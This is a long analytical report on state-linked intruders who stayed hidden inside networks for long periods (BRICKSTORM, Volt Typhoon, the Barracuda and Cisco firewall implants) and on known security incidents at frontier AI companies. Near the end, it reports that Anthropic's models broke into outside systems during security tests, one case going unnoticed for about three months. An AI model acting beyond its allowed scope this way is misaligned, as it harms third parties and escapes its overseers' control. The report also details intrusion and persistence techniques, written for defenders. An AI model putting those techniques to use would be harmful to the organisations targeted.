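Owners usually cannot run security software on appliances, and Yoder and colleagues add that companies often leave these devices out of their equipment lists and central logs. The intruders have put BRICKSTORM on appliances from several manufacturers, often under a file name that looks normal for the device. They also edit the device's startup scripts so that a restart does not remove the program.

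In several cases the group moved from an appliance to VMware's vCenter, which controls an organisation's virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). Anyone with administrator rights in vCenter can copy or delete any of these machines. The intruders logged in with valid passwords, which they had probably captured on the appliance. In one case they also added code to vCenter's login page that could collect users' passwords. They loaded this code directly into memory, without the restart that such a change normally needs.

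In at least two cases the group used vCenter to copy whole servers, including domain controllers, the machines that hold an organisation's Active Directory accounts. Yoder and colleagues print a log that shows how quickly this can happen. At 03:37 on 1 April 2025, someone using the built-in administrator account told vCenter to copy a server called DC01. The copy was ready by 03:42, and the intruder deleted it at 04:05. In the 23 minutes between, the intruder could open the copy's disk and take the file that holds the account passwords in scrambled form. The intruder never switched the copy on, so any security software on it did not run.

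The group typically works through one copy of BRICKSTORM and keeps two or more others on separate appliances as backups. After one victim had started investigating, the group put a new copy on an internal vCenter server. This copy was programmed not to contact the group's servers until a date months later. A team that removed every other copy and then watched its network traffic for a few weeks would have seen nothing from this one.

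In December 2025 US and Canadian agencies published *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, 2025), in which they blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state more firmly than Google had. The agencies found that the hackers were targeting government bodies and IT firms (Larsen, *CISA Confirms BRICKSTORM*). CISA's Nick Andersen said that such hackers were "embedding themselves to enable long term access, disruption and potential sabotage" (Beard, 2025, *CISA publishes malware analysis report detailing China-affiliated actors targeting government facilities*). Mandiant's investigators describe spying, in which the group read the email of key staff and downloaded source code, while the warning about sabotage is a judgement about what the same access would allow.

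### When the logs run out before the investigation starts

In many of these cases Mandiant could not tell how the group got in, because the victim no longer had logs from that time. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder 393 days after the break-in, it has no logs from the first 303 days. The group also ran scripts that erased traces of its entry. Mandiant could show in at least one case that the group had used a flaw unknown to the manufacturer. In others it found early activity by the group on internet-facing appliances but could not prove that the group had got in through a flaw.

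A company in this position does not know which weakness to fix or which accounts the intruder used in the first months, and it may never learn what the intruder copied. It can still replace every credential, as Microsoft did with its signing keys, and fix every flaw it can find. A strong model would help find these flaws, since it can search without knowing which one the intruder used.

Some evidence may survive in server records and old backups. Windows servers keep a separate record of who has connected to them, which often goes back much further than the ordinary logs. In several cases the group had deleted BRICKSTORM from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in backups. A search of the live machines would have found no malware, even though the group had been there and might still have held working passwords.

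Lists of known addresses and files, like those the agencies published for Salt Typhoon, are of little use against this group, because Mandiant found no case of it using the same malware sample or control address against two victims. Yoder and colleagues therefore tell defenders to look for suspicious behaviour. An appliance's management connection should rarely contact anyone except the manufacturer, and an appliance should rarely log in to a Windows desktop. Staff should also be able to explain every copy of a domain controller. The group made its copies mostly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. To make these checks, a company first needs a full list of its appliances, including any it meant to retire but didn't.

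The program has also kept changing. *BRICKSTORM* (2026), a June summary by the security vendor Vega, reports at least 12 distinct samples, written in several programming languages, and confirmed intrusions lasting more than 17 months.

### A removal that lasted a few days

Volexity, the firm that removed the SolarWinds group from a US think tank, described a similar failure in June 2026. A Chinese group it calls VerdantBamboo had been in one organisation's Microsoft cloud systems for at least 18 months. The organisation removed the intruders and thought they were gone, but they returned within days, according to Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*.

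The intruders returned by using stolen administrator credentials to connect to the organisation's firewall, through which they set up remote access for themselves (The Hacker News, 2026). From there they reached other systems and put more malware on a storage device. No new software flaw appears in this account, so better patching would probably not have stopped them, though changing the administrator passwords might have.

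Volexity later found BRICKSTORM on a firewall belonging to the company that managed the victim's IT. The group had infected that firewall at about the same time as it broke into one of the victim's storage systems. An IT provider needs privileged access to its customers' networks, so the group could have returned through the provider even if the victim had cleaned every machine it owned. Telephone companies that removed Salt Typhoon while a partner's network was still compromised faced the same problem.

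### Volt Typhoon: valid accounts and the system's own tools

According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023 after seeing it steal data from critical infrastructure organisations in the US Pacific territory of Guam. The group had been active since at least 2021.

Windows and other systems come with tools that administrators use every day to copy files, manage accounts and run commands on distant machines. An intruder with an administrator's password can use the same tools, a practice known as living off the land. CipherWatch (2026) describes Volt Typhoon as relying on it heavily. Ivanov's personal web page on one intrusion gives the example of vssadmin, a Windows program for making backup copies. It can copy files that Windows otherwise keeps locked, including the Active Directory password file that the BRICKSTORM group took by copying a server.

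Antivirus software mostly looks for malicious files, so it is unlikely to flag vssadmin, a legitimate part of Windows. An alarm on every use of vssadmin would also go off whenever backup staff did their work. As with the SolarWinds intruders, the defender has to know what is normal for a given account, machine and hour, and Volt Typhoon makes this harder by tampering with logs.

One weakness of the method is that an intruder who has planted no software can return only with its credentials, so replacing all of them may be enough to remove it. But defenders first have to know the intruder is there. In practice, the group does plant some software, such as the memory-only programs that Lumen and its partners found.

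US agencies think the group wants more than information. CISA, the NSA and the FBI assess that Chinese hackers are positioning themselves in office networks from which they could reach the systems that run physical equipment and disrupt critical services at a time of their choosing (CISA, *People's Republic of China Threat Overview and Advisories*). McLaughlin (2026) reports in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* that officials worry the hackers could shut off power or block access to ports, which could cause panic or slow a US military response to a conflict.

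The choice of victims fits this judgement. A water company has few secrets worth years of spying, but control of its pumps could be valuable in a war. The evidence shows that the group had access it could use to cause such damage, but the agencies do not claim that it has done so.

According to a TechRadar headline cited by the security vendor Aviatrix, the NSA said that Volt Typhoon was "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure. This could mean that defenders found and removed the intruders they knew about, but the claim is hard to weigh without knowing which networks the agency had examined. More recently, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the group had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The report relied on two anonymous sources, who spoke of activity over the past year,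 according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

### Silent Train: a new route for every session

A login from an address in China looks suspicious even with a valid password, so Volt Typhoon, like Salt Typhoon, sends its traffic through hacked home and small-office routers. In April 2026 CISA and its partners called this a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

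Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) describes the relay system that Volt Typhoon has used since late 2023. Black Lotus Labs is the research arm of Lumen, which carries a large share of internet traffic, so it can see connections that no single victim sees. Lumen also sells security services.

A session began on a rented server outside the United States, passed through hacked devices abroad and came out through a hacked device in the United States, so the victim saw a visit from an American address. Up to six devices stood between the hacker and the victim. The group usually took over each device through a control page that its owner had left open to the internet. It installed only a temporary login service, some keys and a few settings, all of which it deleted afterwards. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), lead researcher Michael Horka says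 the group could build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Sessions averaged about four hours.

The group used more than 27 kinds of device, each for the same role in the chain. Modems made by the Brazilian company Intelbras served only as relays, while Netgear Orbi routers and FortiGate firewalls were exit points in the United States, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*. This consistency seems to have helped the researchers, since Horka says they eventually found a network pattern they could recognise each time. From early 2025 the group also kept some business equipment in the chain for one to three months, giving investigators more time to find it.

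Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years. Many were in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases. The group typically targeted one to five organisations per session and used separate systems for preliminary scanning. Horka warns that his team's count is incomplete.

Volt Typhoon also used Silent Train to break in. Investigations that followed Lumen's warnings uncovered at least four campaigns, and probably a fifth, that used flaws unknown to the manufacturers. The flaws were in programs that control many other machines at once, such as Versa Director, which internet providers use to run their customers' networks. According to Help Net Security, taking over such a program leaves little evidence and means the group doesn't have to move from machine to machine, which is more likely to be noticed.

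These break-ins are better evidence for the value of a lead in finding flaws than the Salt Typhoon case, where carriers had failed to fix weaknesses that were already public. A defender with a strong enough model might have found the Versa flaw before the group used it. Investigators learned of these flaws by following the intruders, which let the manufacturers fix them for everyone, but by then the group had stolen administrator passwords through Versa Director.

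### What the FBI removed in the earlier operation

Before Silent Train, Volt Typhoon relied on a network of hacked routers known as KV-botnet. Most were outdated models in homes and small offices. In an operation that the US government announced in January 2024, the FBI used the botnet's own command system to delete the malware from the routers. It also cut their connection to the botnet.

The operation seems to have achieved its immediate aim. The main part of KV-botnet is now mostly defunct, according to The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*. But a second part, JDY, which Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups had used mainly to scan for targets, survived. It went quiet for about 15 days after Lumen first exposed the network, according to Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*, but by June 2026 it had grown to more than 1,500 devices.

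Volt Typhoon already had Silent Train as a replacement for KV-botnet. Lumen first saw regular Silent Train activity in November 2023, shortly before the first action against KV-botnet, and activity rose after the second action in late January 2024. The group also set up new servers for its older style of network. By September 2024, the security firm SecurityScorecard saw the group moving traffic through hacked routers in New Caledonia, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024).

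The FBI removed malware from the routers that carried the group's traffic, but this did not remove anything from the power companies and government offices at the other end. If the group still had a working password for one of them, it needed only a different route. Taking down relays can interrupt intruders and make their work harder, and it may reveal victims who did not know they had been hacked, but it does not remove the intruders from the victims' networks.

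The same method would not work well on Silent Train. The FBI could send a delete command to thousands of routers because the malware stayed on them and a common system controlled them all. Nothing stays on most of Silent Train's relays once a session ends. Horka calls it "fundamentally difficult to disrupt because there isn't one network to take down". Lumen says it has quietly disrupted Silent Train over the years, but Horka does not expect removing individual pieces to stop the group from rebuilding.

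Blocking Volt Typhoon's known addresses also does little to contain the group, since each new session will probably come from a different address in the United States.

### A year inside, compared with a lead of months

The available figures measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Length | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dwell time of a cyberattack | 11 days | Assured |
| Lag of Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks, a rough guide to a model lead | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
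| Average dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases | 393 days | Yoder and colleagues |
| Time before discovery in Volexity's case | At least 18 months | The Hacker News |
| Volt Typhoon's use of Silent Train | About 3 years | Black Lotus Labs |

The three years for Silent Train are the lifespan of a relay system, not the dwell time in any one victim's network. Dwell time is hard to determine when the intruder logs in with a valid account and tampers with the logs.

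Suppose that these intruders break in at a steady rate, that each stays hidden for exactly 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, and that defenders use their lead only to fix flaws. When the lead begins, some intruders will have just arrived and others will be about to be discovered. Of those inside at that point, 69% would still be hidden after four months and 46% after seven. If stays varied in length around the same average, these shares could only be higher, because very long stays would outlast the lead by more.

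Most intruders are found quickly, as the 11-day figure indicates, but those who stay longer make up a larger share of the intruders present on any given day. If 100 intruders a year stayed for 11 days each and only 10 stayed for 393, about three of the first group and eleven of the second would be inside on an average day. Intruders already inside when a lead begins are therefore much more likely to be long-staying than a list of the year's break-ins would suggest.

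Mandiant's 393-day average leaves out intruders who are still hidden, which biases it downward. It may also be biased upward, because victims who call in Mandiant probably have more serious problems than most. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years after September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. That is much longer than the estimated lead, but it is a forecast, and it covers traces of intruders who have already left.

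A company can't tell from these numbers whether it has an intruder. The numbers also reflect how long intruders lasted against defenders with the tools they had in 2024 and 2025. Defenders who used a strong model to search their networks might find intruders much sooner, and then the 393 days would be a poor guide to the future.

Even a strong model cannot read records that a company has deleted. Black Lotus Labs advises companies to preserve their security records, and a company that now keeps them for two years instead of 90 days would at least have older records to search when a better model arrives.

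## Barracuda and Cisco: implants in devices, and what is known about hardware tampering

The BRICKSTORM group hid on appliances because owners rarely look inside them. An owner who finds an intruder there depends on the manufacturer for a repair, which may fail. In 2023 Barracuda Networks, which makes email security equipment, patched a flaw in one of its products and soon afterwards told customers to replace the devices. Cisco patched its firewalls in September 2025, and a US agency that installed the patch still had an intruder six months later.

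### Barracuda: intruders who rewrote their tools within a day

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is a device that checks an organisation's incoming mail for spam and dangerous attachments. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group that Mandiant calls UNC4841 took over these gateways by email, starting as early as 10 October 2022. When an attachment was an archive, the gateway passed the names of the files inside it to a system command without checking them. The group wrote its own commands into a file name, and the gateway ran them while screening the attachment, so nobody had to open the email. Mandiant thinks the group made its emails look like clumsy spam so that analysts would not investigate them.

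Mandiant is highly confident that the group was spying for China. Almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies, and on some gateways the group searched for the mail of particular people, including academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong and officials in Southeast Asia. According to SC Media, the group reached about 5% of all these gateways.

The group's main back door ran under the name BarracudaMailService. It stayed inactive until it received a special network packet on the ports the gateway uses for mail. The group also had a program that altered the core of the operating system to hide any program whose name began with "Bar" from lists of running programs. An administrator who listed the programs running on a gateway altered this way would not have seen the back door.

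Barracuda found the group in May 2023, and the next three weeks went as follows.

| Dates in 2023 | Barracuda | The intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 18–19 May | Hires Mandiant and discovers the group's activity | Have been on some gateways for seven months |
| 20–22 May | Sends out patches and a script to remove the malware | Alter their two main back doors so that the repair fails |
| 22–24 May | Announces the flaw on 23 May | Work on victims in at least 16 countries |
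| 31 May–6 June | Advises replacement, then repeats the advice more urgently | Begin their most intense burst of activity, with new back doors |

Mandiant saw no newly compromised gateways after the patch, according to SecurityWeek, but the intruders held on to gateways they had already taken over. They renamed the main back door's file, removed labels in its code that would have helped an analyst, and moved the instruction that started it to a different script. They did this within about a day, so they must have been watching their victims closely. Mandiant concluded that the group had anticipated the advice to replace the gateways, TechTarget reports, and had prepared extra back doors, which it saved for a smaller number of victims.

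One of the extra back doors read commands hidden in the headers of incoming emails, which a mail gateway has to accept. Another sat in the gateway's database and ran with full control of the device, according to CISA. An owner who copies the old database to a new gateway to keep the old settings could copy the back door too.

On 6 June, Barracuda told customers to replace affected gateways "regardless of patch version level", in a notice quoted by AusCERT, an Australian security organisation. The FBI later gave the same advice. Krebs on Security noted that manufacturers rarely tell customers to remove a whole line of hardware. The implants may not have required this. Larsen and colleagues describe changes to the operating system and the mail software but none to the firmware underneath, so wiping the gateways and reinstalling everything might have worked. However, owners had no good way to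 confirm that a wipe had succeeded, and the group had just defeated one repair, so replacement was the instruction they were least likely to get wrong.

Victims still had work to do beyond the gateway. The group had copied certificates, the files with which a server proves its identity, and Mandiant found what looked like victims' certificates on the group's servers. The group also scanned more than 50 sections of one network in nine days, looking for other machines. Larsen and colleagues therefore told victims to replace every password and certificate that had been on the gateway and to search the rest of the network. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) includes a separate note for customers who had managed the gateway with one of their organisation's most powerful accounts.

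The flaw was a single line of code that passed unchecked text to a system command. This is a well-known mistake, and a model that reads source code would have had a good chance of finding it. If one had found it before October 2022, none of these customers would have needed a new gateway.

### Cisco, 2025: code that runs before the operating system

The campaign Cisco calls ArcaneDoor began in late 2023 with attacks on Cisco's ASA firewalls, devices that control which traffic may enter a network. The NCSC's *Line Dancer* describes one of the programs the intruders used in that period, which existed only in the firewall's memory. The NCSC asked owners who found it to contact Cisco before restarting the device, presumably because a restart would destroy the evidence.

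In May 2025 government agencies asked Cisco to help with new attacks on an older family of these firewalls, the ASA 5500-X series. Cisco (2025) is highly confident that the same group was responsible. The group used flaws that Cisco did not know about. To hinder investigators, it switched off logging, intercepted the commands that administrators typed, and crashed devices before anyone could examine them. Cisco's engineers found one of the flaws after studying recorded traffic and firmware from infected firewalls.

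Some of these firewalls had altered versions of ROMMON, the Cisco firmware that starts them. Software updates normally don't change ROMMON, so an intruder's code there still runs at every start and can tamper with the updated operating system. NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* uses the name RayInitiator for the implant that the group wrote into these devices. RayInitiator survives restarts and upgrades, and the group used it to load Line Viper, a second program that carried out the group's commands.

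Cisco's newer firewalls have Secure Boot, which checks that startup code carries the manufacturer's signature before running it. Cisco saw altered firmware only on models without Secure Boot. The six models it lists as compromised are the 5512-X, 5515-X, 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X and 5585-X. Cisco had stopped supporting three of them by mid-2023, and support for the other three was due to end on 30 September 2025, five days after it disclosed the attacks.

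Cisco removed this firmware implant with an update, although such implants are often described as beyond the reach of a patch. On five of the six models, the fixed software checks ROMMON as it starts. If the software finds the implant, it deletes it, records this in a file and restarts the device. Cisco could write this check because it had a sample of the implant to study. It also advised owners of any compromised firewall to trust none of its settings, and to reset it and set it up again with new passwords, certificates and keys.

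On the same day, 25 September 2025, CISA issued *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive that required civilian federal agencies to do more than install the update and gave them about a week to do it.

1. Agencies had to identify all their Cisco ASA and Firepower devices. (Firepower is a newer line of firewalls.)
2. By the end of the next day they had to send CISA a copy of the memory of every ASA hardware device that faced the internet.
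3. If CISA found signs of an intruder, the agency had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on, which preserves the contents of its memory.
4. If CISA found none, the agency still had to disconnect for good, by 30 September, any model whose support was ending. An agency that could not do so had to update the device and explain its plans for retiring it.
5. Agencies had to update the devices they were keeping, and send CISA a full inventory by 2 October.

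### Firestarter: a shallower implant that outlasted the fix

CISA noted in the directive that Secure Boot on Firepower devices would detect this kind of firmware change. Cisco had no evidence at the time that the group had compromised the newer models. So CISA required memory copies from the older hardware, but only the update for Firepower devices that ran Cisco's newer firewall software.

On 23 April 2026, CISA and the NCSC revealed that the group had also been inside a Firepower firewall at a US civilian agency. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, the group first used Line Viper to get at the firewall's settings, credentials and encryption keys. Shortly afterwards it installed a back door called Firestarter. The agency then applied Cisco's September fixes, which closed the flaws but did not remove Firestarter. In March 2026, nearly six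 months after the break-in, the group used Firestarter to put Line Viper back. CISA (2026) warned that such intruders could "re-access compromised devices without re-exploiting vulnerabilities".

According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, Firestarter runs in the memory of the firewall's main program and prepares for a restart only when one is about to happen. It does not modify the code that Secure Boot protects.

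1. An administrator restarts the device, and the operating system signals its programs to stop.
2. Firestarter responds to the signal by saving a copy of itself in a file that looks like a log. It also adds an instruction to the list of things the device does at startup.
3. The device starts again, follows the list and runs Firestarter.
4. Firestarter puts the original list back and deletes the copy it has just used.

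Pulling out the power cord removes Firestarter, because the device sends no signal and the second step never happens. The ordinary commands for restarting or shutting down the device do not remove it. Between restarts, a search of the device's storage may find no trace of it.

Firestarter sits higher in the system than RayInitiator and is much easier to remove, but it lasted longer at this agency because nobody knew to look for it. In September, Cisco had been highly confident that upgrading would break the group's attack chain. That was true for firewalls the group had not yet entered. According to Cisco Talos, the flaws were already public when the group used them to plant Firestarter. If so, the group may have broken into some firewalls in the short time between the release of the fix and its installation, and a defender who had found the flaws earlier would have protected those victims.

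Cisco lists the Firepower 1000, 2100, 4100 and 9300 series and the Secure Firewall 1200, 3100 and 4200 series as products that Firestarter can affect, but not the older 5500-X series. CISA had seen the implant in use only on a Firepower device running ASA software, according to The Stack. Cisco and CISA have not blamed any country. The security firm Censys earlier said it had compelling evidence that a group based in China was behind ArcaneDoor.

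Cisco recommends wiping affected firewalls and reinstalling their software. It advises against simply cutting the power, which can damage the device's disk or database, but US officials accepted that risk. SecurityWeek reports that CISA ordered agencies to check and update their devices by 24 April and hard-reset them by 30 April. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told its providers to check and update every listed device that faced the internet and then cut its power, even if they had found no sign of Firestarter.

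### Checking a device from the outside

An administrator normally checks a device by logging in and listing what is running, or by running a scanner on it. Both methods depend on the device's operating system, which the intruders in the Barracuda and Cisco cases had altered to hide things. A scanner that reads only the operating system's files also misses a firmware implant, because firmware sits beneath the operating system.

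Investigators therefore prefer evidence that they can examine outside the device. Other machines can record its network traffic, and CISA found Firestarter by noticing suspicious connections from the agency's firewall. Investigators can also copy the device's memory, which The Stack describes as the only real way to spot Firestarter. They can copy its storage too, and most of the physical Barracuda gateways had two removable drives for this. To check firmware, they read the code out of the device and compare it with the manufacturer's original, or check the manufacturer's signature on it.

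Each of these methods can miss something the others would show. A copy of the memory may not include firmware that has finished running, and a copy of the storage can miss a program that exists only in memory. Traffic records show a back door only when somebody uses it. Comparing firmware with the manufacturer's original is the strongest test for it, but an owner usually needs the manufacturer's help to do this. A strong model might speed up the analysis once someone has extracted the code.

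A check for one implant also goes out of date easily. Cisco first told owners to look for a process called lina_cs and said any result meant the firewall was compromised. A week later it added a test for false alarms, because a genuine Cisco process with that name sometimes gets stuck. Cisco also warns that the group could change the name.

### Tampering with the hardware itself

Investigators in the Barracuda and Cisco cases found altered software and firmware. They did not report added chips or changed circuit boards, which would remain after any reinstallation.

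The best-documented case of tampering with equipment before it reaches the buyer involves the United States. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published internal NSA documents that describe the agency intercepting routers and other network equipment on the way to foreign customers, adding implants and sending the packages on. Since the account is the agency's own, the practice is hard to doubt. The documents cover selected targets and do not show that tampered equipment is common.

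The best-known claim about added chips is disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, a US company, and that some of the servers had gone to Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Bloomberg made further claims about Supermicro in February 2021, and the company rejected those too. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg did not produce an altered board. Independent experts could settle the question by examining one, so the lack of a board counts against the story. It does not disprove the story, because a government that had such a board might keep it secret.

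Bloomberg's claims were about data-centre servers and the NSA documents were about network equipment, so neither involved AI chips. An AI company buys all three, often through several suppliers, so the lack of a confirmed case involving AI chips is only mildly reassuring.

To check a circuit board, an inspector can photograph or X-ray it and compare it with the manufacturer's design or with a board known to be good. The inspector must take the machine out of service and have an untampered reference. Looking inside a chip is harder and usually destroys it. Software running on the machine helps little, because an added component may not appear in anything that software can read.

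### When replacement costs less than proof

Proving that a device is clean can take several kinds of evidence and specialists to interpret them, and even they can rule out only the implants they know how to recognise. The agencies that updated their Firepower firewalls in September 2025, as CISA asked, still could not have ruled out Firestarter. Replacing the device, like resetting every password, avoids the need for proof.

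Replacing a device like a mail gateway is therefore often the easier choice. An organisation typically has only a few, and another unit can do the same job within days. The case for replacing a device is stronger if the manufacturer no longer supports it, because the owner will have to retire it anyway and the next flaw may never be fixed. This is presumably why CISA made agencies disconnect unsupported firewalls even after a clean result.

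A manufacturer that publicly tells customers to replace a device before they are able to also warns the intruders, who can move elsewhere in the network while the old device is still connected. TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately* reports that two days after the notice of 6 June, Barracuda had still not explained how the replacement would work. The group's most intense activity came at about the same time. An owner can limit this risk by isolating the device first, as Barracuda and Mandiant advised, but then has to manage without it until the new one arrives.

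An AI company could replace a handful of firewalls on suspicion, but replacing thousands of servers full of AI chips in a data centre would be very expensive and could take months, even if the manufacturer had enough to sell. The company would more likely reinstall the firmware from a trusted copy, cut the power to clear anything that exists only in memory, and monitor the servers' traffic from separate equipment. If the implant were a physical component, the first two steps would not remove it, and the company would have to detect it through its traffic.

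## Frontier AI companies: what is known about intruders already inside

No public evidence shows that a state intruder has a foothold at a leading AI company. A few incidents are publicly known, but none has a proven link to a government. Officials, the companies and one former researcher have also given many warnings.

### Two break-ins

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where staff discussed the company's newest technology. According to fZone's *Hack vývojářů z OpenAI vyvolává mnohé obavy*, a Czech article based on *New York Times* reporting, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Managers told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was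 a private person with no known ties to a foreign government.

They may have been right, but the FBI could have compared the break-in with others it had investigated. Stolen staff messages can also help an attacker later. Midnight Blizzard used information from stolen emails to access some of Microsoft's source code.

The second break-in was part of a test. Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems, and in October 2026 a US startup called Cathedral reported that it had broken in. Its researchers first spent a few days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed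 that Cathedral had entered some sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the startup had not reached source code or model weights.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising the *Washington Post*, reports no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed the fixes. The response was quick, but Cathedral intended to report what it found, while a state group would have tried to stay inside.

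An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration concluded that Chinese hackers would have little trouble doing the same. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, called the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its software suppliers better. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral sells cyber services to the US government, so it benefits when officials are alarmed.

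Anthropic had been using its strongest models to search its own systems since at least the spring, but these flaws were in other companies' products. A lead in AI models helps with such products only if their makers also have the stronger models, or if Anthropic is allowed to test the products itself.

### Employees as intruders

An employee can steal secrets without breaking in. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors told the jury that he had moved more than 500 files. A 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. While uploading the files, Ding also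 pursued jobs and investors in China, and prosecutors said he had an intern scan his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out part of the verdict, finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government during the months in question. He applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme later in 2023. The theft convictions remain, with a sentence one day short of a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his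 business network.

The case is the best-documented theft of AI secrets, and it ended without proof that a state was behind it. None of the reported files were model weights, but an employee copied files for almost a year from a company with one of the best security records in the industry.

OpenAI caught a suspected insider much sooner. On 30 September 2026, staff who search its offices for surveillance equipment found a recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television in San Francisco. OpenAI said the device was built to evade detection and could secretly transmit data, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that the recorder had been there for two days and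 that the FBI found an identical one in his bag.

The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations. The reported charge does not involve working for a government, and no court has yet decided whether he is guilty. OpenAI says it has no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data. It reduced his access gradually and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. US agencies similarly advise victims of state hackers not to alert the hackers too early.

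CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors about state hackers, applicants who use false identities, and outsiders who put pressure on its staff. Companies going public list many risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic also states as fact that people with false identities have already tried to get jobs there.

Jacob Coxon goes much further, saying there is a 90% chance that Chinese spies already work at OpenAI and Anthropic and could steal their progress at any time. He spent three years on AI training research at the two companies, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster citing the *South China Morning Post*, so he presumably knows how they handled staff access. NDTV reports his complaint that they vet staff far less strictly than defence contractors do. Neither outlet reports any evidence from him about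 a particular spy.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. He has reason to worry about its effects, because researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than Americans do, according to the think tank MacroPolo. The share does not show how many of them spy, and a vague accusation casts suspicion on all of them.

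Coxon's 90% may still be a reasonable estimate of the chance that there is at least one spy. If each spy's presence is independent of the others, a 90% chance of at least one means expecting about 2.3 on average. In a hypothetical combined workforce of 10,000, that would be one person in about 4,300. Showing that China could steal the companies' progress whenever it likes would take much more evidence, because the spy would have to be one of the few people who can copy the weights, or be able to get their credentials. A spy in the sales department could see much of what Cathedral saw, but that would not be enough to run the model.

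### Why the lack of a known case proves little

The public would hear about a state intruder only if the company noticed it and disclosed it. The BRICKSTORM group went unnoticed for more than a year on average. AI companies have missed security incidents too. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, and a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar points out that one of these incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The April incident happened in another company's test environment, so it is not direct evidence of how well Anthropic monitors the machines that hold its weights.

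OpenAI's silence in 2023 shows that a company may notice an intruder and not disclose the breach. Disclosure rules might not change this much. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a framework for AI law that counts copying a model's weights without permission, or maliciously changing them, as a "critical safety incident". A hidden back door that nobody has yet used to steal or alter weights would not meet that part of the definition.

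Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a certain company has a state intruder. If the public would have had a 20% chance of learning about such an intruder by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 44%. If that chance were 80%, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to 17%. The dwell times in earlier cases suggest that 20% is closer to the truth. Silence is therefore weak evidence that the companies have no state intruders, and it does not support Coxon's claim.

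### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues at RAND grade a company's protection of its weights by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough size of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
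| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking services | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The most valuable AI models would presumably be a top priority for at least one state. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

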